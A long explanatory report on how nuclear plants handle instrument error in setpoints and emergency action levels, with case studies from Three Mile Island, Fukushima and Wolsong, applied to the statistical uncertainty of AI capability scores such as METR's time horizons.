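The assumed isotopes can be wrong too. Some of the radioactive material in a reactor decays within hours, so a release soon after shutdown has a different composition from one a week later. The dose per curie and the detector's response may also differ.

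For these reasons, the crew stops using the pre-calculated reading once it has an actual dose assessment. The assessment is essentially the same calculation, but it uses measured instead of assumed weather and estimates the release from the plant's condition. On the windy day, the assessment would give 3.3 millirem, and the 20,000 counts per minute would no longer justify an Alert.

Errors in the monitor's readings can still carry over into an assessment. NEI pointed out in the 2022 draft that the models take their inputs from radiation monitors, flow monitors and weather instruments. If the stack monitor reads 20 percent low, a dose estimate based on it will probably be about 20 percent low. According to NEI's 2024 summary, Revision 7 has a new section on past problems with the instruments that support dose projections, with an instruction for plants to verify that these instruments are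 properly calibrated and maintained.

Field surveys are a more independent check. Teams with portable instruments measure radiation at or beyond the boundary, and an Alert EAL is met if they find more than 10 milliroentgen per hour (roughly 10 millirem per hour) and expect it to continue for at least an hour. The surveys don't depend on assumptions about the weather or a working stack monitor, but getting people to the right place takes time.

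Under NEI's 2022 draft, plants would normally have classified releases by dose assessment and field survey. A plant would have needed pre-calculated readings only if it lacked an acceptable backup method for assessing doses. The final version kept these readings for all three classes. They are cruder than a dose assessment, but a crew can compare a displayed number with a listed one in seconds, without running a model.

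### Staying within the instrument's range

A calculated threshold may be higher than the monitor can accurately measure. In the example, the General Emergency threshold is 2,000,000 counts per minute. If the monitor is accurate only up to 1,900,000, the threshold is about 105 percent of its highest accurate reading. NEI suggests that engineers could then set the EAL at 90 to 95 percent of that reading, or 1,710,000 to 1,805,000 counts per minute. These values correspond to roughly 855 to 900 millirem, so the plant would declare the emergency slightly early.

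If the monitor is accurate only up to 1,000,000, the same approach would set the threshold too low. A reading of 950,000 corresponds to 475 millirem, so a General Emergency declared at that reading would start protective measures for the public at less than half the intended dose. NEI therefore lets engineers drop a monitor when the calculated value exceeds about 110 percent of its highest accurate reading. They then look for another indication.

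NEI advises against using "off-scale high" or "off-scale low" readings as thresholds for declaring an emergency, because operators may be unable to tell such a reading from an instrument failure. An off-scale high reading also puts no upper bound on the release. AI tests have a similar problem. Once Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, the scores no longer put an upper bound on the models' ability.

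NEI also has engineers look for automatic features that could spoil a reading, such as an auto-purge that flushes the monitor when the reading reaches a certain level. The monitor might never reach a threshold set above that level, even one within the range printed on the instrument.

### Setpoints for automatic protection

A reactor's protection system automatically shuts the reactor down if, for example, pressure in the reactor rises too far. The setpoint is the instrument value at which this is meant to happen. Federal regulations require plants to choose it so that the automatic action corrects the situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. Safety limits protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material.

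NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), which endorses a 2018 standard from the International Society of Automation, describes one accepted way to choose a setpoint. Engineers start with the analytical limit, the actual pressure by which the safety analysis assumes that the protective action has begun. They can't use that value as the setpoint, because the instrument may read low.

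An earlier draft of the guidance, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), distinguished the setpoint, which is a fixed number, from the "trippoint", which is the actual pressure at which the system acts during operation. The trippoint equals the measured setpoint plus an unknown error. Engineers can estimate how large that error is likely to be and place the setpoint far enough below the analytical limit to allow for it.

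The error they allow for is the total loop uncertainty, the combined error of the whole instrument channel from the sensor to the final output. Suppose the analytical limit is 100 units of pressure. The sensor could be wrong by 2 units, the equipment used to calibrate it by 1, and the electronics by 1.5. These errors are random and independent, so they are unlikely all to reach their extremes in the same direction at once. Engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root, a method known as root-sum-of-squares:

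√(2² + 1² + 1.5²) = √7.25 = 2.69

Suppose the channel also tends to read 1 unit too low. This is a bias, which pushes the same way every time, so the engineers add it in full. The total loop uncertainty is 2.69 + 1 = 3.69, and the setpoint can be at most 100 − 3.69 = 96.31. (For a quantity that is dangerous when it falls, such as the water level in the reactor, the setpoint lies above the limit instead.)

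If the engineers had simply added all four errors, they would have got a total of 5.5 and a setpoint of 94.5. That would leave more margin before the limit, but the setpoint would be closer to normal pressure, which can cause needless shutdowns if the gap is too small.

The smaller allowance depends on the errors being independent. If heat in the same room affected both the sensor and the electronics, their errors would tend to occur together. The engineers might then add 2 and 1.5 to get 3.5 before combining the result with the remaining random error of 1. The random part would be 3.64 instead of 2.69, and with the bias included, the setpoint would have to drop to 95.36, even though no single instrument had become less accurate.

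### How sure the error estimates must be

Each random error in the calculation is an estimate. Earlier versions of the standard included a method for combining these estimates but set no criterion for how cautious each one had to be. The 2018 version sets a 95/95 criterion, which requires a range that covers 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence.

The 95 percent of cases describes how the instrument behaves, while the 95 percent confidence describes how much evidence the engineers have about that behaviour. If an instrument's errors follow a normal distribution and the engineers know their spread exactly, a range of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average covers 95 percent of cases. If the engineers have estimated the average and the spread from 100 measurements, they need about 2.23 standard deviations to be 95 percent confident that the range covers 95 percent of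 cases. With 30 measurements they need about 2.55, and with 10 about 3.4. A plant with little data therefore has to set its equipment to act earlier, even if the instrument is very good.

When there are too few measurements for a usable statistical estimate, the standard calls for engineers to choose a bounding value, one they can argue the error will not exceed, and to document the basis for it. They then treat this value as if it met the 95/95 criterion. So even the strict method relies on judgment in these cases, but engineers make that judgment in advance and in writing, so a reviewer can challenge it.

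### Checking that the setpoint still holds

An instrument may change after engineers finish their calculation, so plants test each channel periodically. Before adjusting anything, technicians record the value at which the channel trips, called the as-found value. They then check whether it falls within the as-found tolerance, a band around the expected value.

Suppose technicians left a channel set at 96 units, with an as-found tolerance of 0.8 on either side. If they later found it at 96.5, they could readjust it and return it to service. A value of 95 would be outside the band, even though the channel would have acted early and the reactor would have been safe. The NRC uses a two-sided band because a large shift in either direction may mean that the instrument isn't working as expected. When a channel is found outside the band, the plant must evaluate it immediately, before returning it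 to service, and take corrective action if it is not operable.

A cautious engineer uses a large estimate of the error when calculating the setpoint, which leaves more margin below the analytical limit, but a small estimate when setting the as-found tolerance, because a wide tolerance band could hide an instrument that is starting to fail.

The NRC reports that allowing too little for drift and changing conditions caused operational problems, and that some setpoints may have let plants operate outside the values in their licences. When plants introduced formal programs to evaluate setpoints, they found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with their engineering calculations. Many older limits had never been based on a consistent, formal analysis.

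The NRC and outside parties have discussed drift, the gradual change in an instrument between calibrations, at length. In an NRC example, a pressure transmitter may drift by 0.25 percent of its calibrated span every six months, according to its manufacturer, and the plant intends to leave it in service for 24 months, or four six-month periods. Adding the drift from each period gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 percent, while combining the four values by root-sum-of-squares gives 0.25 × √4 = 0.5 percent.

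Simple addition is right if the transmitter keeps drifting the same way, and root-sum-of-squares is right if the drift in each period is independent of the last, so that some of it tends to cancel. Engineers can't tell which is true from the manufacturer's figure, but they might be able to from the plant's own records. NRC guidance from 1991 describes how plants can use results from past calibrations to justify a longer interval between them. The smaller root-sum-of-squares figure is supported if the as-found values for a group of transmitters scatter around the old settings, but not if nearly all of them have moved upward.

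How much the choice of drift estimate matters depends on where engineers use it. Suppose the errors in the pressure example didn't include drift, and the calibrated span is 200 units, which makes the two estimates 2 units and 1 unit. If engineers treat drift as one more independent error, the highest permissible setpoint falls to 95.65 with 2 units of drift and to 96.13 with 1 unit. The difference is only about half a unit because the other errors contribute so much. If the engineers concluded that the drift always made the instrument read low, they would have to add the full 2 units as a bias, and the setpoint would fall to 94.31. In the as-found tolerance, where drift may be one of the largest terms, doubling the estimate could nearly double the width of the band.

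The 2018 standard gives more guidance on drift and on tolerances for periodic tests. An engineer without good records could follow its reasoning about caution and use the 1.0 percent figure for the setpoint and the 0.5 percent figure for the tolerance.

A plant can ask the NRC to approve a setpoint control program, including the calculation method. Once the program is approved, the plant can revise individual setpoints without asking the NRC to approve each change through a licence amendment. A similar arrangement might be useful to an AI regulator, since tests change much faster than legislation, but the regulator would first need a method it trusted.

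### The looser standard for emergency action levels

Instruments used for EALs don't have to meet the stricter standard. NEI states that they need not be safety-related, be subject to a requirement in the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence), or run on emergency power, although some EALs do rely on safety instruments. NEI asks engineers to aim for reliable instruments that the plant routinely maintains. The threshold should lie within the instrument's calibrated range and should not be an off-scale reading.

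NEI's generic scheme leaves out monitors around the site perimeter, partly because plants may not maintain them as well as other equipment and partly because the surroundings can affect their readings. It also leaves out systems that continuously project doses in real time, which many plants don't have. A plant can ask the NRC to approve an EAL based on either.

The 2022 draft allowed an instrument's display to be outside the control room if staff could still assess the EAL and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the event. NEI would also let a plant propose a slower instrument if the plant documented the expected delay and the NRC accepted it. For damage to used fuel, the draft suggested requiring some combination of monitors so that one reading would corroborate another.

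The looser standard makes sense mainly because the instrument is often the smallest source of error. In the stack example, if the estimated dose is 10 millirem, a 4 percent instrument error means the true dose could be anywhere from 9.6 to 10.4. If the weather diluted the release three times more or less than expected, the true dose would be about 3.3 or 30. Applying the 95/95 criterion to the stack monitor would be expensive and would barely improve the dose estimate, so engineers gain more by measuring the wind.

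People also check the reading before they declare an emergency, and they can classify the event by a different EAL if they find that the monitor is broken. An automatic shutdown happens without that check, so engineers have to allow for monitor errors in advance.

A rule that only required an AI developer to notify a government would be closer to an EAL. A rule that automatically halted development at a certain test score would be closer to a safety setpoint. For that kind of rule, regulators would need an estimate of the test's error, enough data to support the estimate, and a triggering score set some margin below the ability they feared. Zhang and colleagues' proposal for automatic safeguards is closer to the setpoint.

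The exemption from emergency power is harder to defend on these grounds. A plant may lose power in the same accident that the instrument is supposed to reveal, and uncertain weather does not justify leaving operators with a blank display. Calibration cannot prevent a loss of power, nor can it stop an accurate reading from misleading operators about what is happening in the reactor.

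## How nuclear indicators fail and what the rules do about it

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a working indicator light led operators to believe that an open valve had closed. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the instruments. When workers got one water-level gauge running again, its reading was wrong by metres.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, and a relief valve opened to let some coolant out. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The plant had added this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to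 close.

Another sign was the high temperature in the pipe downstream of the valve, but the valve had been leaking for some time, so operators were used to the pipe being hot. No instrument directly measured the depth of water over the fuel, so operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the coolant system. That level was high because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. Operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

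The temperature and pressure readings together would have shown that the coolant had reached saturation, the point at which water boils at a given pressure. The Commission found that the operators knew the concept in general but had never been trained specifically on its dangers in the core. The plant's owner believed that saturation had also occurred in an incident the year before, but nobody had stressed the hazard to the operators.

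Later that morning, staff looked at the thermocouples, temperature sensors at the top of the core. The plant computer printed question marks in place of any reading above 700°F, so technicians measured the sensors' signals by hand. Some readings were above 2,000°F and others were implausibly low, and the technicians' supervisor decided that the whole set was unreliable. The core was in fact badly damaged, and about half of it melted.

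The low readings were a poor reason to dismiss the high ones. According to a memo in the NRC's files, a thermocouple of this type that fails outright gives either no reading or a very low, erratic one. A very hot core that had destroyed some of its sensors would therefore be expected to produce a mixture of very high and very low readings. The memo treated the accuracy of the surviving sensors as a separate question, and their readings could have been quite inaccurate. But even if a reading of 2,000°F had been wrong by several hundred degrees, the actual temperature would still have been unsafe.

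### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

The tsunami reached Fukushima Daiichi on the afternoon of March 11, 2011, and Unit 1 lost its power and instruments. Workers connected temporary batteries, and at about 9:20 p.m. a gauge showed water 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. At 10 p.m. it showed 55 centimetres. TEPCO, the plant's owner, later estimated that the water had fallen below the top of the fuel at about 6 p.m. and that the fuel was already damaged when the gauge came back on. TEPCO recalibrated the gauge in May and found the water at least 5 metres below the top of the fuel. The fuel was about 4 metres long, so none of it would have been under water in its original position.

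The gauge compared the water in the reactor with a reference column of water in a pipe that was supposed to stay full. Suppose the reference column is 10 metres high and the water in the reactor stands at 4 metres. If we ignore differences in density, the pressures at the bottom differ by the equivalent of 6 metres of water, and the gauge subtracts this from 10 to get 4. Now suppose the accident heats the containment and boils away half the reference column, while the reactor level falls to 2 metres. The difference is now 5 − 2 = 3 metres, but the gauge still subtracts from 10, so its reading rises to 7 metres when the real level is 2.

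Overheating thus caused an error that concealed the overheating. A second gauge of the same design would have helped little, because the heat would have affected its reference column too. Radiation measurements were more informative. Before 10 p.m., the plant had barred workers from the reactor building because radiation was rising, which was hard to explain if the fuel was safely under water.

### Drift without an accident

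Instruments can also fail unnoticed during normal operation. *Regulatory Positions on Safety Related Setpoints and Instrumentation Uncertainty of Wolsong Units* (Zhu, Lee and colleagues, 2000) describes a case at Wolsong, a South Korean plant with Canadian-designed reactors. Each reactor has two shutdown systems that monitor the water level in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbines. Both systems shut the reactor down if the level falls too low. In August 1999, an inspector found that many of the second system's level transmitters, which turn the level into an electrical signal, had drifted out of tolerance.

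| Unit | When checked | Transmitters out of tolerance, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolsong 2 | 1998 outage | 9 |
| Wolsong 2 | 1999 outage | 8 |
| Wolsong 3 | 1999 outage | 8 |
| Wolsong 4 | 1999 outage | 6 |
| Wolsong 4 | 1999, while running | 5 |

Some transmitters had drifted past even the values that the safety analysis assumed, so the reactors might have been operating outside the conditions in which engineers had shown them to be safe. The plant was supposed to calibrate the transmitters every three or four years, but the problem appeared within two years. At Unit 4, some were out of tolerance after a few months of operation.

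The plant had been testing the system every week, but the test covered only the electronics that compare the signal with the setpoint, not the transmitter that produces the signal. A channel could pass every week while its transmitter drifted. Unit 2 had shown the same problem in 1998, but neither the plant nor the regulator fully understood it then, partly because calibration data were hard to get.

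The designers had used different transmitters in the two shutdown systems so that one defect would be less likely to disable both. Zhu and colleagues argue that such diversity is justified only if the second type performs as well as the first or stays within its specified limits. Otherwise the plant gains some independence but loses accuracy. But having two systems also provided a remedy, because staff could compare their readings. The plant began doing this weekly and had to recalibrate any out-of-tolerance transmitter within a week.

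### Thresholds that crews could not assess

The instruments behind emergency action levels (EALs) have also had problems. The 2012 handbook refers engineers to the NRC's published findings and violations concerning EAL instruments, and NEI revised its guidance on these instruments in Revision 7 partly because of inspection findings.

Some EALs depended on readings that plants could not reliably get. One EAL for shut-down reactors was based on a low water level in the large coolant pipes. Many plants measured this level with temporary instruments that either could not read low enough or became unreliable near the bottom of their range. Under Revision 6, plants with this problem were to leave the EAL out. Revision 7 replaced it with one based on the consequence of low water, a loss of cooling flow for more than 30 minutes, which operators can readily see in the control room. The new EAL gives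 slightly less warning, but NEI notes that the flow stops very soon after the water gets too low for the pumps.

NEI also deleted an EAL based on a rise in coolant pressure during shutdown, because many plants could not accurately read small changes and sometimes had no working pressure instrument. For radiation monitors inside containment, it kept the calculated thresholds but added a warning that the listed reading corresponds to damage to 2 percent of the fuel cladding under assumed conditions, and that the actual percentage may be higher or lower.

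Twelve years passed between the two revisions, so for more than a decade a plant could have had an EAL that its crew couldn't assess. Even if the threshold had been calculated correctly, the crew couldn't have used it without an instrument reading to compare it with.

### Instruments for accidents

The main American guidance on accident instruments, Regulatory Guide 1.97, predates the Three Mile Island accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-34*, the agency issued the guide in 1975 and revised it in 1977. Industry representatives called one provision impractical, objecting to the wide instrument ranges it described and to the implication that plants should monitor accidents worse than those they were designed for. The agency was still working out how to apply the guide in 1979, and the memo enclosing its draft completion report was dated March 28, the day of the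 accident.

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a second revision, *Instrumentation for Light-Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants to Assess Plant and Environs Conditions* (1980), which specifies the quantities to monitor and the range each instrument should cover, including ranges for accidents beyond the design basis. It notes that plants had sometimes chosen an instrument's range to suit its alarm or automatic setpoint. Such an instrument can detect that something has gone wrong, but it may go off scale just when operators need to know how bad things are. The guide calls for instruments that stay on scale throughout an accident. A containment pressure monitor, for example, should read up to the pressure at which the containment would burst.

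The guide sets stricter requirements for instruments whose readings matter more. The strictest category covers key variables, which most directly indicate whether the plant is performing a safety function or whether a barrier has failed. By that standard, the signal sent to a valve is a poor substitute for a measurement of the valve's position. Instruments in this category must withstand heat, radiation and other accident conditions for as long as operators need them. They must run on standby power, with batteries if even a brief interruption would be unacceptable. Backup instruments can be good commercial equipment. The guide recommends using a plant's normal instruments for accidents too, upgraded where necessary, because operators know them best.

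No single failure, on top of those caused by the accident, should deprive operators of the information they need to judge the plant's condition. Two channels may not be enough. If one gauge shows 4 metres of water and its twin shows 1.5, the operators know that something is wrong but not which gauge to believe. Where such a disagreement could lead them to defeat a safety function, the guide calls for further information. This can come from a third identical channel or from one that measures something else with a known relationship to the water level. The channels should be electrically independent and physically separate.

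If two identical gauges disagree because one has a faulty circuit, a third can show which one is wrong. At Fukushima, heat in the containment caused the error, so all three gauges might have given the same wrong reading. A diverse channel, which measures a different quantity, protects better against that kind of failure, but operators then have to interpret two quantities instead of comparing two readings of the same one.

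The guide is an accepted way to satisfy the regulations, not a regulation itself, and later improvements do not automatically reach existing plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) added variables for managing severe accidents, but the agency said it did not intend to impose the new version on plants that already held licences. It did impose one change after Fukushima, where the pools that store used fuel lost their cooling but kept enough water to protect it. In 2012 the NRC ordered every American plant to fit each pool with a main and a backup water-level instrument, independent power for both, and a display that staff could reach after a severe event. NEI then wrote three EALs that use the new readings.

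### Checking a reading before acting on it

Because the handbook requires a valid indication, deciding whether to declare an emergency involves cross-checking. If a high stack monitor reading is correct, for instance, radiation inside the building will probably be up too. If nothing else has changed, the monitor may be faulty.

This requirement could be dangerous if applied carelessly. The supervisor at Three Mile Island doubted the thermocouples, and a rule requiring "no doubt" about an indicator might seem to support him. Two other parts of the scheme limit the danger. Staff must validate readings quickly enough for a timely declaration, so they cannot delay a decision indefinitely by continuing to check. If they conclude that the instruments have failed, the failure may itself require a declaration.

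### When information is missing

Several EALs are met when the crew cannot get a reading. The entries below are from Revision 7. When the water level in a running boiling-water reactor (the type used at Fukushima) is unknown, the emergency class follows from the rule for counting barriers.

| What the crew lacks | Other conditions | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One or more key readings for 15 minutes | The reactor has tripped or emergency cooling has started | Alert |
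| All coolant temperature and level readings for 15 minutes | Cold shutdown or refuelling | Unusual Event |
| Reactor water level for 30 minutes | Cold shutdown or refuelling, with signs of a leak | Alert |
| Reactor water level for 30 minutes | Cold shutdown or refuelling, with signs that the fuel is uncovered | Site Area Emergency |
| Reactor water level | Boiling-water reactor, running or recently shut down | Site Area Emergency |
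| All AC and vital DC power for 15 minutes | Reactor running or recently shut down | General Emergency |

For a boiling-water reactor, an unknown water level counts the same as one that cannot be kept above the top of the fuel. The crew treats the coolant boundary as lost and the fuel cladding as potentially lost. With two barriers affected, it must declare a Site Area Emergency. An American crew in the position of Unit 1's, with no power and no readings, would have had to declare a General Emergency after 15 minutes. This addresses much of the worry about EAL instruments that lack emergency power, because the most severe loss of power requires the highest class of declaration whether or not any instrument still works.

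Revision 7 also relaxed some of these rules. Under Revision 6, an unplanned loss of control room indications for 15 minutes was an Unusual Event even if the reactor was running normally. NEI deleted that EAL, arguing that the risk was low and that plants had procedures for the situation. It also extended the wait before a declaration from 15 minutes to 30 when the water level is unknown and there are signs of a leak, because large volumes of water and many staff are usually available during a shutdown. In these cases, NEI now wants other evidence of trouble, or a longer wait, before missing information leads to a declaration. That seems reasonable if the other evidence comes from instruments that still work.

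The rules apply the same principle to a release whose start time is unknown by assuming it has already lasted 15 minutes. Suppose a stack monitor's display fails at 9:30 and returns at 10:00 with a reading above the threshold. The crew can't tell whether the release began at 9:31 or 9:59. Without the assumption, they might start timing at 10:00 and wait until 10:15. Contrary data override the assumption. For example, if a technician had checked the stack at 9:55 and found no release, the release could be at most five minutes old.

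NEI does not always resolve uncertainty about timing this way. Under Revision 6, any of five kinds of sudden change in the plant called for an Alert when combined with a loss of indications. Revision 7 keeps only the two in the table. According to NEI, the other three posed too little risk, and crews had trouble determining when they had started. Finding out could take a detailed review of computer logs, which is too slow for a decision that must be made within 15 minutes.

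None of these rules would have helped much with the relief-valve light or with the Unit 1 gauge after its power was restored. Both instruments gave plausible readings, so a crew that believed them would have had no missing information to report. Only comparing the readings with other evidence could have exposed the errors.

### Judgment and overlapping indicators

The Emergency Director can use judgment to declare any of the four emergency classes in situations the list does not anticipate. Revision 7 makes explicit that the shift manager can do this too. The Director can also judge that a barrier is lost or potentially lost when no listed threshold for that barrier has been met. At Unit 1, for example, a Director who distrusted the gauge could have judged the fuel cladding lost because radiation was rising.

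Revision 7 removed the row for other plant-specific indications from the barrier tables because plants seldom used it, but kept the row for judgment. Judgment is a weak safeguard against a misleading instrument because the person exercising it has usually seen the same instrument. The operators at Three Mile Island used their judgment all morning, and it was wrong largely because the indications were wrong.

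The overlap between EALs is a stronger safeguard. In some accidents, the crew will see barriers fail and, at about the same time or soon after, radiation readings exceed separate thresholds. NEI describes this redundancy as intentional. Any one EAL is enough for a declaration, so an instrument that wrongly reads low cannot prevent the declaration if another indicator detects the accident. If three independent indicators each had a 10 percent chance of missing an accident, the chance of all three missing it would be one in a thousand.

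Using more indicators also produces more false alarms. If a plant had 20 independent indicators, each with a 1 percent chance of a false high reading in a given year, the chance of at least one false reading that year would be about 18 percent. Validation removes many of these readings before they lead to declarations. Both calculations hold only if the indicators fail independently, and a shared power supply or a hot containment can make several fail together.

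The nuclear scheme therefore relies on many imperfect indicators that crews can check against one another, so no single one has to be dependable. It also often treats missing information as a reason to declare an emergency. A rule based on a single AI test score would have neither protection. To add them, regulators would need other evidence about the model that was unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the score. They would also have to decide in advance what to assume when a developer had not run a test or could not interpret the result.

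## Random error and drift in AI capability scores

To set a capability threshold the way engineers set a setpoint, a regulator would first need to know how far off a test score is likely to be. Ordinary statistics can estimate one kind of error, which comes from the chance selection of test tasks. Other errors come from how the tests are built and from models becoming too capable for the tests to measure.

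### A score of 60 percent and a threshold of 65

Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 tasks, a score of 60 percent. The evaluators want to know what share it would solve of all tasks of that kind, and the 200 are only a sample. If the tasks are independent, the standard error, which is roughly the typical gap between the score and that wider share, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, about 6.8 points, so it runs from 53.2 to 66.8 percent.

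Suppose a rule requires a declaration at 65 percent. The model scored five points below that, but 65 lies inside the interval, so the test does not rule out that the model is over the threshold. If the true rate is 60 percent, another team with 200 fresh tasks would get a score of 65 or higher about 8 percent of the time. Two such teams would get scores on opposite sides of the threshold about 15 percent of the time. If the true rate were 65 percent, this would happen about half the time.

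Random error is larger when tasks are related. Evaluators often write several tasks around one theme, and a model that can't handle the theme may fail them all. If the 200 tasks come in 40 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 200 tasks carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error is 6 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 48 to 72 percent.

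Running the model more times on each task has a limited effect on random error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model behaves like this on 200 independent tasks and succeeds half the time on the mixed third. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points with one run per task, 3.0 with six runs, the number METR uses, and 2.9 with unlimited runs. An evaluator who treated all 1,200 runs from the six-run case as independent would report 1.4 points, less than half the correct 3.0.

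Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 models. When a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83 percent of cases. A fit that treated the attempts as independent would have predicted about 60 percent.

A regulator could remove most of this error by defining the threshold as a score on one fixed list of tasks. The only remaining error would be the variation between runs, which is 0.8 points in the example with six runs per task. Like a stack monitor reading of 20,000 counts per minute, the score would be precise, but someone would still have to show what it implied about the wider ability, including performance on tasks that aren't on the list.

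Faulty tasks cause an error that repetition can't reduce. If the automatic check on 10 of the 200 tasks rejects every answer, a model that can solve 68 percent of the sound tasks will score about 64.6 percent and will tend to stay below the threshold however often the evaluators run it.

### Uncertain human times

Time horizons have a further source of error because the human completion times they are based on are themselves measured. METR typically collects about four human attempts at each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's estimate instead.

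In a March review of its own methods, METR (2026) estimated that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest will include many whose length was overestimated, so these errors tend to inflate the best models' horizons rather than cancel out. A rough correction lowered the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR had little confidence in the corrected figure and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

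*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) made a correction in the opposite direction. It accounted for people who attempted a task and failed, which raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every task length is wrong by the same factor, all the models' horizons shift together and the slope of the trend stays the same. A trigger based on the pace of progress would therefore be less affected by this error than one based on a horizon level.

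### How the intervals grew

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and put the best model of the day at about 50 minutes. In September 2025, METR (2025) estimated a time horizon of 105 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1, with a 95 percent interval from 50 to 195 minutes, a roughly fourfold range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discussed the much wider interval for Opus 4.6, from about 5 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range.

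METR calculates these intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random, then tasks within them and attempts at each task, refits the curve, and repeats this many times to see how much the horizon varies. The intervals therefore include random variation from the selection of tasks and attempts, but not errors in the human completion times or the choice of curve.

The intervals widened mainly because there were few long tasks. METR's set had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. Few were long enough to show where Opus 4.6's success rate fell to one half, so the estimate depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.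 The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it fell to one half at a longer task length.

Suppose a law had required a declaration once a model's horizon reached eight hours. Opus 4.6 was well over that threshold on METR's main estimate, but it fell below it when METR's calculation used only the private tasks (7 hours 11 minutes) or corrected for noisy human times. METR had also recently fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. METR correctly says that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within its published intervals, but those intervals are too wide to reassure a regulator much. A binding rule would have to specify the tasks and the calculation as well as the threshold.

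In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, if an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the date a model crosses a threshold is uncertain by 3.6 months either way. The two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 are about 13 months apart at the same pace.

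METR's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". On its coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, so human performance is less useful for telling the best models apart. The work that models still find hard, such as choosing a research direction, often has no automatic check. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. These grades also depend on a few experts' opinions, which adds a source of error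 that automatically checked tasks don't have.

### Leaked tasks and new test versions

A test score can drift, as a pressure transmitter's readings can. One cause is contamination, which occurs when test material leaks into a model's training data. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out, which raises its score without improving the ability the test was meant to measure.

One check is whether a model does suspiciously well on public tasks. About 15 percent of METR's set is public. Leaving those tasks out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10 percent, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40 percent. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in machine-learning research. On one of them, the previous model had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found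 no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at this type of task, and that a handful of tasks can change a horizon substantially.

That is probably right, but an equivalent of the as-found check on nuclear instruments would have suspended use of the 12-hour reading until someone explained the gap.

Scores can also shift because evaluators replace the test. Costa's August 2026 audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both the first and second versions of its task set. The slope relating second-version scores to first-version scores was about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, so a twofold difference between models on the first version became about 2.3-fold on the second. A threshold written for one version would need converting for the other, and seven models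 are too few to do that well. The slope's 95 percent interval ran from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculated that reliably detecting a 10 percent change in scale would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

Costa suggests repeatedly testing a fixed panel of models whose weights are public. The panel would work like the small radioactive source that technicians hold against a detector between calibrations. Nobody has to know the panel's true ability, only that it hasn't changed. If its scores change by more than random error would explain, the cause must be the test or the software around it. The panel would not reveal contamination in a new model, though.

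### Scores near the ceiling

A model that solves nearly every task is the AI counterpart of an off-scale reading. Suppose each of 200 independent tasks takes a person two hours, and the time-horizon curve has steepness k = 1. The horizon in hours is then 2 × P / (1 − P), where P is the success rate. A score of 60 percent gives a horizon of 3 hours, with an interval from about 2.3 to 4 hours.

A score of 97 percent has a narrower interval, from about 93.6 to 98.6 percent, using a formula suited to extreme scores. But the corresponding horizon is about 65 hours, with an interval from 29 to 143 hours, so the estimate of ability is less certain even though the score is more precise. At a score of 100 percent, the data put no upper limit on the horizon.

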